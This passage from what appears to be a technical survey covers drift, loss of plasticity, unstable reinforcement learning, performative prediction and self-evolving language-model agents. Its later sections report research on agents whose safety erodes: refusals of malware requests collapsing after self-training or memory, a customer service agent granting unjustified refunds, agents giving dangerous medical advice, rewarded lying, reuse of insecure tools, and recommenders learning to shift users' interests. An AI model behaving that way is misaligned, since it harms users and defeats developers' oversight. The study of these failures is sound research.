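rate = η³·γ⁴·(n − 1)(n + 2)/(16·(1 − γ))

Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast, and there is no drift without the penalty. The drift can be extremely slow. With ten inputs, a learning rate of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.04, a representation would take on the order of 200 billion steps to turn by about one radian. With three inputs and a learning rate and penalty of 0.1 each, the same turn would take about seven million steps.

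Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that familiar inputs drift less. In their approximation for networks with many inputs, an input presented half the time drifts slightly less than half as fast as the others. This matches the odour experiments, where familiar smells had more stable patterns.

Unlike the network in the label-noise example, this one has no flatter solution to move towards, so its drift has no preferred direction. The drift cannot cause a wrong output after a shift, because the second layer compensates for every input. But a separate monitor that reads the hidden layer would gradually become unreliable unless someone retrained it. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expect similar drift in non-linear networks but did not test them. In those networks, the two layers might not compensate so exactly for unfamiliar inputs.

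### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on new data overwrites what a network learned from old data. It differs from the drift described so far because the new data push the parameters away from the old solution. The network may learn the new task perfectly well, but developers can detect the forgetting by testing the old task again.

Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn, can go unnoticed while the task stays the same, because the network needs little further learning for a task it already does well. The decline becomes noticeable when the task changes and the network has to adapt. In the steering example, feedback at the fork could correct a bad difference between the weights, but a network that has lost plasticity might correct it very slowly or incompletely.

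Psychologists described loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000. The preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated it over thousands of image-classification tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues published a more extensive study, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. Every task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

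The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear network or below, depending on the learning rate. Its earlier training had thus removed most of the benefit of having several layers.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five new classes of image at a time, up to 100. It kept training on the old classes too, so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

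### A simulated ant on a changing floor

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to walk forwards quickly and efficiently. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, so the ant had to relearn its gait. The standard algorithm PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. A specially tuned optimiser reduced the damage, but performance still declined over later changes.

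More surprisingly, when friction was constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. A reinforcement learner's data change whenever its behaviour changes, so it has to keep learning even in a constant environment. Loss of plasticity can therefore become visible without an external shift.

Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they were active for almost no inputs. A dormant unit contributes almost nothing to the output and receives almost no gradient, so ordinary training rarely revives it. The remaining units had become more alike, and the weights had grown.

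Large weights can slow learning without affecting the output. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activity to a standard size. As *SingularClip* (2026) explains, multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. The overall size of those weights is therefore an undetermined direction. The gradient g is always perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem each update with learning rate η makes the weight vector θ longer:

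‖θ_new‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²·‖g‖²

If the weights double in size, the gradient halves, and an update of a given size turns the weight vector only half as far. The network then learns about a quarter as fast at the same nominal learning rate. Weight decay counteracts growth in the weights.

### Replacing the least useful units

To restore plasticity, Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which combines ordinary training with occasional replacement of units. It estimates the usefulness of each hidden unit from the strength of its activity |h| and the sizes of its outgoing weights:

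utility(next) = 0.99·utility + 0.01·|h|·Σ|outgoing weights|

The algorithm gives the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so a new unit doesn't affect the output at first. It also protects new units from replacement for a set number of updates, because their low utility would otherwise make them the next to be replaced. In the experiment with 100 classes, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

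This eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment. In the ant experiments, combining it with a slight penalty on large weights kept performance improving over 50 million steps at constant friction. The penalty alone helped less because the weights became so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs continuing randomness to remain plastic. Their results don't fully support a claim this general, because on the sequence of two-class tasks, penalizing large weights was enough to keep performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The changes in their experiments were also abrupt, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the environment changes gradually.

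Later work has also made the causes less clear. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation worsened the problem, but *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) cites work in which normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights was highly effective. When *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) tested networks on two-class image tasks, weight size distinguished the network designs but not the training methods. The paper also cites a finding that networks with larger weights are not consistently less plastic.

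### Language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). They trained the models on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) at a time. After each cycle through the languages, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

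The two smallest models learned Vietnamese less efficiently after every further cycle from the first onwards. Larger models at first benefited from what they had learned in other languages. The result for the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline, and every model eventually declined. The researchers reset the optimiser before each task, so the cause must lie in the weights. They estimate that the decline begins after

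T = 0.000013·P^0.8269

tasks of 5 billion tokens each, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by only about 77%. For 1 billion parameters the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion about 9 trillion. Llama-3-8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, would already be past that point. But this extends the formula to models more than twenty times as large as any in the experiment, and the measured effects were small.

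Models trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity, though one with 27 million parameters did so more slowly. It took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. The loss can therefore go unnoticed for a long time when the training distribution is fixed, because the model never has to learn a new language.

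None of the proposed causes explained all the results, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues write that they have not found a "smoking gun". Of the three models they examined closely, the one with 12 million parameters lost the most plasticity, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle. In the model with 106 million parameters, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while learning got worse.

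Longer initial training can also make a language model more vulnerable to forgetting. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its initial training. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was initially better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. But after both were trained to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on a test of reasoning. The researchers did not see this decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

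In smaller models that Springer and colleagues trained, random changes of a given size did more damage the longer a model had trained. For small random changes, the expected rise in loss depends on a weighted sum of the same curvatures that label noise reduces. Continued training evidently made these models more sensitive, so training does not always lead to flatter solutions in the way the label-noise theory describes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count the OLMo result as loss of plasticity, but Springer and colleagues attribute it mainly to forgetting, because fine-tuning erased more of what the model had learned before. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage but also limit how much the model can learn.

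Stronger weight decay during initial training may improve a model's plasticity. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger decay can make a model worse at first but better after fine-tuning. A developer who chooses between models only by their initial error could therefore reject the more adaptable one. Starting again from random weights restores plasticity but discards what the model knows. In a language model experiment in *FIRE* (2026), a complete reset did no better than continuing with a model that had already lost plasticity.

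## When learning becomes unstable after a shift

A network that has lost plasticity learns too little from new data. A shift can also have the opposite effect, so that a learner's updates enlarge errors they used to reduce. This can happen even when the update rule stays the same, because its effect depends on the data it receives and on how strongly those data depend on the learner's own output. In the simplest cases, each round of learning multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor, and learning becomes unstable when that factor exceeds 1.

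### Two states and one weight

Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward they can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects an estimate after every step by moving it towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the learner corrects one estimate with another instead of waiting for the actual outcome.

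Suppose an environment has two states. The first always leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and neither gives any reward, so both true values are zero. The agent has a single weight w and estimates the two values as w and 2w. With a discount of 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9·2w = 1.8w, and the target for the second is 0. TD learning multiplies the gap between target and estimate by the slope of the estimate, which is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second. Before multiplication by the learning rate, the updates are

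from the first state: (1.8w − w)·1 = 0.8w

from the second state: (0 − 2w)·2 = −4w

The first update moves w away from zero, because raising the first estimate raises its own target even more. The second update moves w back. If a share p of the updates comes from the first state, the average update is

0.8p·w − 4(1 − p)·w = (4.8p − 4)·w

This points towards zero only while p is below 5/6. The table shows what happens if w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.01.

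| Share of updates from the first state | Average update | w after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.6w | less than 0.000001 |
| 80% | −0.16w | 0.17 |
| 90% | +0.32w | 22 |
| 100% | +0.8w | about 2,900 |

An agent that learns from its own complete episodes gets half its updates from each of the two states, so its learning is stable. If it instead learns from a log, and a fault deletes the last step of more than four in five episodes, over 5/6 of the updates come from the first state and learning becomes unstable. This happens even though the environment and the correct values have not changed.

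The instability may not show at first. If w is exactly zero, both updates are zero whatever the value of p. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes zero as a repelling equilibrium in a similar example, meaning that a learner exactly at zero stays there, but any small error grows. If all updates come from the first state, an error of 0.001 takes about 870 updates to reach 1.

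### The deadly triad

The example is a variant of one by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which the second state usually leads back to itself. If it always did, its update would be only (1.8w − 2w)·2 = −0.4w, and the threshold would fall from 5/6 to 1/3. Updating both states equally often would then cause divergence. An agent that learned from its own experience would still avoid divergence, because it would spend nearly all its time in the second state. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves a general version of this result for estimates that are linear in the weights. TD learning converges if it samples states as often as they occur in the long run, and can diverge if it samples them at other frequencies.

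Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the dangerous combination the "deadly triad". It consists of bootstrapping, function approximation (estimating many values with shared parameters) and off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. In the two-state example, removing any one of them restores stability:

- Without bootstrapping, the target for the first state is the actual outcome, zero, so both updates reduce w.
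- With a separate parameter for each state, raising the first estimate doesn't raise its target.
- With data from the agent's own episodes, the second state supplies enough corrections.

Leemon Baird published another counterexample in 1995. In it, five outer states lead to one inner state, but the learner updates all six equally often, and its weights grow without bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program that also used bootstrapping and function approximation but learned from its own games.

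TD learning treats the target as fixed, although it also depends on w. Baird's remedy was to follow the true gradient of the squared error, which includes this dependence. In the example, the error in the first state is 0.8w, so the true gradient step is −0.8·0.8w = −0.64w, which always reduces w. However, this method generally converges to a different solution from TD learning. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names two later methods, gradient TD and emphatic TD, as the most important solutions for evaluating a policy.

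A smaller discount also helps because it makes the learner rely less on its own estimates. In the example, the first state's update is (2γ − 1)·w for a discount γ, so a discount of 0.5 or less is safe whatever the data. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) studies how small the discount has to be for a broader class of environments. However, a smaller discount also makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards.

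A common measure is a target network, a copy of the value estimates that supplies the targets and is refreshed only occasionally. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, point out that this only slows the divergence in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example. The two-state calculation shows why. If the copy has the weight w′, then w moves towards 1.8p/(4 − 3p)·w′ before the next refresh. That is closer to zero than w′ only if p is below 5/6, the same threshold as before. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that several linear algorithms converge if they combine a modified target network with a penalty on large weights. Like leakage in adaptive controllers, the penalty stabilises learning but also shifts the solution.

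### Value estimates in deep networks

Deep reinforcement learning often combines all three parts of the triad and still works. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN, a network that learns to play Atari games from stored experience, with 336 settings on each of 57 games. No true value could exceed 100, so any higher estimate was wrong. With ordinary Q-learning, which bootstraps from the best action's estimated value, estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs. The rate was 94% when the learner bootstrapped after one step and 21% when it first counted ten steps of real reward.

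However, no run's estimates grew without bound. They often rose above a million and then fell below 100 again, which resembles bursting in adaptive controllers. Van Hasselt and colleagues produced the same pattern in the small example by adding a second adjustable weight, so flexible networks may be able to recover in ways that a single weight cannot. But under ordinary Q-learning, larger networks had impossible estimates more often, and agents usually played worse in runs with such estimates.

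Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied the problem in larger networks that update several times after each step in the environment. They trained simulated robots with standard algorithms and stopped a run when its value estimates or its training loss became enormous. With four updates per step, they stopped 31 of 64 runs with a two-legged walker and 11 of 32 with a four-legged ant within 80,000 steps. The runs with each robot differed only in their random seeds.

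Early growth in the estimates helped predict which runs would fail first. Among pairs of runs that could be ranked, the run whose estimates had grown faster by step 15,000 failed first 78% of the time for the walker and 98% for the ant. At that step, the estimates in runs that later had to stop were typically still less than a hundredth of their final level. The share of dormant units gave no early warning of failure. In another task, networks with more than three quarters of their units dormant kept improving. Dormant units and runaway estimates are therefore separate problems, although researchers have called both loss of plasticity.

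These networks were a deliberate stress test, with 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation. Networks of the standard size, with 256 units per layer, kept their estimates bounded on the walker task for 40,000 steps even with 16 updates per step. Adding a normalisation layer to the large networks reduced the number of stopped runs from 17 to 0 out of 32, but the median reward was lower. The environments stayed the same throughout, so the experiments show how a learner can become unstable without an external shift, but don't measure how often a shift would cause instability.

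### Training a language model on an older model's answers

Reinforcement learning for language models can also use data from an outdated policy. One program generates answers and another uses them to update the model. To save time, the first program may keep using old weights while training continues. It may also store the weights at low precision, which slightly changes the probabilities of its answers.

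Li, Zhou and Lan compared these two sources of error in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tried two corrections. Importance sampling, the standard correction for covariate shift, gives more weight to tokens that are more probable under the current model than under the copy that generated them. Score centring removes the part of the update that depends on the rewards only through their average.

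| Correction | Accuracy with a low-precision copy | Accuracy with an outdated copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model began at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when it trained on answers from an accurate, current copy. Score centring therefore corrected the effect of low precision but not that of old weights. Li and colleagues explain that the error from low precision stays about the same size, whereas the gap between old and current weights grows with every update. Any bias that remains after the correction affects the next update and widens the gap further.

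Importance sampling limits this feedback only while the weights remain fairly equal. Their effective sample size, as a share of the actual sample, is

(average weight)² / (average of the squared weights)

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of tokens, is 1 if all weights are equal. If 99 tokens have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 13, it is 0.47, because that one token has so much influence. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it fell below one half at step 11. At the same step, the run began to differ from a normal run by more than two normal runs differ from each other.

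Li and colleagues therefore refresh the outdated copy whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. Together with their other corrections, this prevented collapses in the larger model. In the smaller model, accuracy was 31.7%, no better than with the two simpler corrections combined. The threshold comes from short runs on one puzzle, so it may differ elsewhere.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch between the two programs changes during training, and disputes the view that it is a fixed numerical error. Li and colleagues found that the purely numerical part stayed roughly constant, but only over 40 steps. *Beyond Precision* proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals, which keeps the mismatch at a safe level.

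### Models that change the data they learn from

A model can also become unstable even when all its data are current, if people act on its predictions and so change the data it learns from next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

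Many organisations respond to changing data by retraining their models. Let θ be the parameters of the current model and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using it. Retraining finds the parameters that minimise the loss on D(θ), then puts them into use, which produces new data. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for this process to converge involves three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature that the loss has in any direction. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change by one unit. If G(θ) is the result of retraining, then

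‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (ε·β/γ)·‖θ − θ′‖

A change in the old parameters moves the data by at most ε times as much, which changes the slope of the loss by at most ε·β times as much. Since the loss curves by at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most ε·β/γ times the original change. Repeated retraining therefore converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Suppose a website predicts how many thousand people will watch a video and promotes videos according to the prediction. Without promotion, each video would attract 1,000 viewers, and every 1,000 predicted viewers bring in another ε thousand. If the site trains on squared error, γ and β are equal and the threshold is 1. Each retraining sets the prediction to the audience last observed:

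θ(next) = 1 + εθ

If the prediction starts at zero and ε = 0.5, its next values are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and it settles at 2. If ε = 1.1, the next values are 1, 2.1, 3.31 and 4.64, and the prediction keeps growing until something outside the equation, such as the number of people online, stops it.

Now suppose the prediction has settled at 2 and the site moves promoted videos to its front page, which raises ε from 0.5 to 1.1. The next predictions are 3.2, 4.52 and 5.97. Each new model fits the latest data perfectly, so the site's engineers would find no fault in any one round of training. The error appears only after each model goes into use, and it grows by 10% with each round.

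Retraining more gently, by moving the model only part of the way to each new estimate, helps in some cases. For example, a traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers avoid roads where they expect a jam. A negative ε represents this kind of feedback. With ε = −1.1, the rule gives 1, −0.1, 1.11 and −0.22, and the swings keep widening. If the model moves only halfway to each new estimate, the swings die out and it settles near 0.48. At ε = 1.1, moving halfway only slows the growth, because every step is in the wrong direction.

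Learning is also more likely to stay stable if some of the data is unaffected by the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if this share is at least α, the threshold rises to γ/((1 − α)·β). If half the website's training examples came from videos it had not promoted, predictions with ε = 1.1 would settle at about 2.2.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if any one of their assumptions does not hold, retraining can fail for some data and losses. If the loss has no curvature, for instance, the model can jump between two extremes forever, however weakly the data react to it. The training loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex, so the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about all three assumptions.

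A system that doesn't meet the theorem's condition may still be stable. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model, using data on 18,357 people who could adjust three of their ten recorded features to get better scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people reacted weakly, but didn't settle when they reacted strongly. Only one of the tested sensitivities, 0.01, met the condition. The data were real, but the researchers chose how people reacted, so the simulation doesn't show how sensitive actual borrowers are.

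Learning can also be stable and still lead to a bad outcome. The bank's model may settle on predictions that are accurate partly because they lead to high interest rates, which cause some of the defaults.

The stable model may not even have the lowest error. Suppose the chance that a coin lands heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. Retraining settles at a prediction of 75%, which is correct. A prediction of 83% is too high, since the real chance is then only 77%, but its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because raising the chance of heads makes the coin more predictable. Retraining never finds this solution because it treats each set of data as given, but a learning algorithm that took account of the model's influence on the data could.

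### A new training method and an old incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined what happens when developers unintentionally change the learning algorithm in this way. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions, but also by making its users more predictable or driving away unpredictable ones. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training.

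In one test, an agent plays a repeated game against its own previous choice. Cooperating costs it 0.5 in the current round and adds 1 to its reward in the next. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The designers want the agent to consider only the current round, so it should always defect. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to influence its future situation.

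Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning many learners at once. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still considered only the current round. Even so, many agents learned to cooperate when the population was large and T was small.

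The selection step explains much of this. It compares agents by their reward on the last step of the interval. If the interval has at least two steps, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 on that step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection favours the cooperator. The threshold is therefore the interval length at which some part of training starts to compare results that earlier actions have influenced. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised the total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step.

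But population-based training also produced cooperation with intervals of a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent's successive choices are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it receives the benefit of its earlier choice as it cooperates again, which makes cooperation look better than it is. To test this, they used Q-learning with a discount of zero and no outer algorithm. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and longer runs showed no sign that this would stop. But this happened only from a specially chosen starting point, and otherwise the agent always learned to defect.

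One proposed remedy is context swapping, in which several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, which is a competitor, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and one-step intervals. In every run, it also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation. A second test, in which a model could make one number easier to predict by giving a wrong prediction for another, had similar results.

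Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused larger changes than equally accurate models trained without it. The researchers designed the simulation so that users would change under any recommender, so the result concerns only how much the training method added.

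Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The copies of the environment started with the same users, but as the groups' interests diverged, the best recommendations for one copy were no longer the best for another. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made the recommender learn less well. The method seems to depend on the copies staying similar, which is hard to ensure when the learners are changing the copies.

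## Language-model agents that keep learning in use

The learners described so far store what they learn in their parameters. A language-model agent can also store it in its harness, which is the software around the model. The harness includes the system prompt, saved notes, tools and the code that controls when the model runs. The agent's behaviour can therefore change between tasks even if its weights stay fixed. Researchers call an agent self-evolving if it revises its own weights or harness from experience.

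Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent by four parts, θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow). After each task, an evolution function f updates one or more of them:

θ(next) = f(θ, τ, r)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. Designers choose f to improve performance on tasks. Shao and colleagues use the term misevolution for updates that lead to undesirable or harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, usually starts from deliberately flawed training data.

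| Channel | What goes in | What changes | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tasks the agent sets itself and its own solutions | Weights | Whether it still refuses harmful requests |
| Memory | Records of past tasks and their ratings | Text added to later prompts | Whether a highly rated action served the user |
| Tools | Code that the agent writes or finds online | The programs it can run | Whether the code is secure, at first and in each new use |
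| Workflow | Scores on a set of tasks | The order and combination of model calls | Whether the best-scoring workflow is also safe |

Shao and colleagues tested all four channels on benchmarks and in simulations, and did not follow any agent in ordinary service. For three of the channels, they compared safety before and after the updates:

| Channel and system | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
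| Model, Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Safe answers to harmful requests | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| Model, Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Refusals to write malware | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model, SEAgent | UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory, SE-Agent | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow, AFlow | Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% |

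### Retraining on self-generated tasks

In Absolute Zero, one model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. A Python program checks the solutions, and the model earns reward for correct answers and for problems of a useful difficulty. The reward does not depend on how the model answers harmful requests, so training doesn't correct those answers if they change.

All four Absolute Zero models became less safe on every benchmark that Shao and colleagues gave them. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Meanwhile, the 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 19.9% to 31.7%. Two of the four models started from base models, which normally have little safety training to lose, so their results are weaker evidence of how well such training survives.

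SEAgent operates a computer and learns from increasingly difficult tasks that another program matches to its current ability. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions of a kind it had previously refused, such as inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. Part of the rise in completed unsafe tasks may reflect greater skill, since its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor also rose, from 13.0% to 40.5%. But a separate measure of whether the agent intended the unsafe action also worsened in most categories, which greater skill alone would not explain.

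### Whether the decline is cumulative

Shao and colleagues conclude that each step of self-training gradually erodes a model's safety. They ran 200 steps of self-training on each of two 7-billion-parameter models and tested the models on HarmBench every ten steps. The smoothed curves slope downwards. If the coding model's total decline was about 7 points, as in the table, that is 28 of 400 answers, or between one and two answers per ten-step interval. The curves therefore support a downward trend, but can't show that every step contributed to it. They also can't show whether the decline would continue beyond 200 steps.

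Memory led to a sudden collapse in safety in a simulated customer service agent that Shao and colleagues followed for 100 rounds. Safety was stable until round 60. In the ten rounds before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, but the collapse followed an identifiable event rather than a long series of small changes.

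A control experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests that self-evolution may add no danger of its own. They first checked the problems and solutions that the coding model had generated and found nothing harmful. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions in the ordinary way, without self-play. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than after self-play, which lowered it to 63.5%.

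Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to improve at the task may be the main cause, and describe the test as preliminary. The test compares two ways of training on self-generated problems, so it can't show the effect of the same amount of training on problems written by people. Earlier work they cite on harmless fine-tuning suggests that such training could also weaken refusals. A self-evolving agent still poses a practical difficulty that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, because developers don't choose its data and may not know when its behaviour has changed enough to need another test.

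### Notes from past successes

SE-Agent, a coding agent, went through three rounds of 50 ordinary software problems and condensed its experience into strategies. With these strategies in its prompt, it solved 60% of the problems instead of 46%. It also refused far fewer requests for malware, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The content of the notes may not explain the whole change. Before the agent had any memory, its prompt was a single sentence calling it a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt also told it repeatedly to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues did not report testing the same instructions with irrelevant notes. The wording around a request seems to affect refusal rates. Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of the malware requests at the start of one of their experiments and 36.3% at the start of another.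 Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% without reducing its success on software problems.

In a second test, Shao and colleagues checked whether agents would repeat actions that had earned high ratings but did not serve the user. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with notes on three past successes and three past failures. In one medical case, the notes favoured reassurance over sending people to hospital, and Gemini-2.5-Pro advised someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the notes, none of the seven models chose an unsafe action in any case.

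In one run, the automated judge found unsafe actions in 39 of 40 cases for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 23 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5. GPT-5 made no unsafe choices in sales or finance, and Claude made none in finance. When a user planned to steal from a grandmother's retirement account, Claude refused to help even though its notes recorded successful risky investments. Shao and colleagues think that high stakes make a model's safety training more likely to override its notes.

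The notes also rewarded the wrong thing, so the initial fault resembles a badly written reward. Shao and colleagues print an evaluator prompt from a sales scenario in the simulation with live feedback. Under this prompt, the evaluator gives high ratings only to representatives who lie about the product. Such tests show that memory can carry a bad incentive into later tasks, but they don't measure how often real customers provide one.

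### Tools and workflows

When an agent saves a program and reuses it later, it also reuses any flaws in the program. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which the first task invited the agent to write a tool and the second let the agent reuse it in a situation where that was risky. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite files outside the chosen folder. The researchers promised the agents a reward for helpful tools and did not ask for a security review. Depending on the model, agents behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks.

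In some of these cases the tool was vulnerable, while in others the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. A tool can also become unsafe in a new setting. One agent wrote a program that removed names and telephone numbers from customer data, then applied it to medical records, where it left ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues did not measure how often agents that wrote new code for every task would make the same mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reuse.

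Agents were even less careful with code from elsewhere. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects, then asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.28% of the samples. When prompted to assess safety and refuse unsafe projects, it refused 69.0%, so it could evidently detect many of the problems but did not check for them unprompted. This test required an attacker and measured a single decision, so it shows a weakness that self-evolving agents can have but does not show a gradual change in their behaviour.

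The workflow result may come from the step that selects an answer. AFlow tried different combinations of model calls for 20 rounds and kept the one that did best on programming problems, which raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%. The chosen workflow produced three answers and selected one. Shao and colleagues found that this selection step could favour more detailed solutions, including harmful ones.

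Before the change, the model refused 36.3% of malware requests. If the three answers were independent and the selector always chose code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only if all three answers were refusals, with probability 0.363³, or 4.8%. The observed refusal rate was 5.6%. Answers to the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how safety can fall sharply even if no individual call becomes less safe.

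### Adapting without forgetting

These experiments measured safety after agents had improved at one kind of task. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how ordinary performance changes when the tasks change. They kept the weights of Gemini 3.6 Flash fixed and let three methods update its harness, so the loss of plasticity that occurs in neural networks during long training could not affect the results.

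ReasoningBank saves a note after every task and, for each new request, retrieves the note from the most similar earlier task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, and that section applies to every task. Meta-Harness can rewrite the prompt, notes and controlling code, but keeps a change only if it improves accuracy on a validation set from the current kind of task.

The agents worked through four streams of tasks in blocks of 50, without being told when a block ended:

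- In topic drift, they wrote queries for three different databases in turn.
- In workflow drift, they first handled requests with missing information, where they had to ask the user, then requests that were complete, where asking counted against them.
- In domain drift, they moved from simulated science experiments to calling software functions and then to database queries.
- In compound drift, two database blocks preceded the two workflow blocks.

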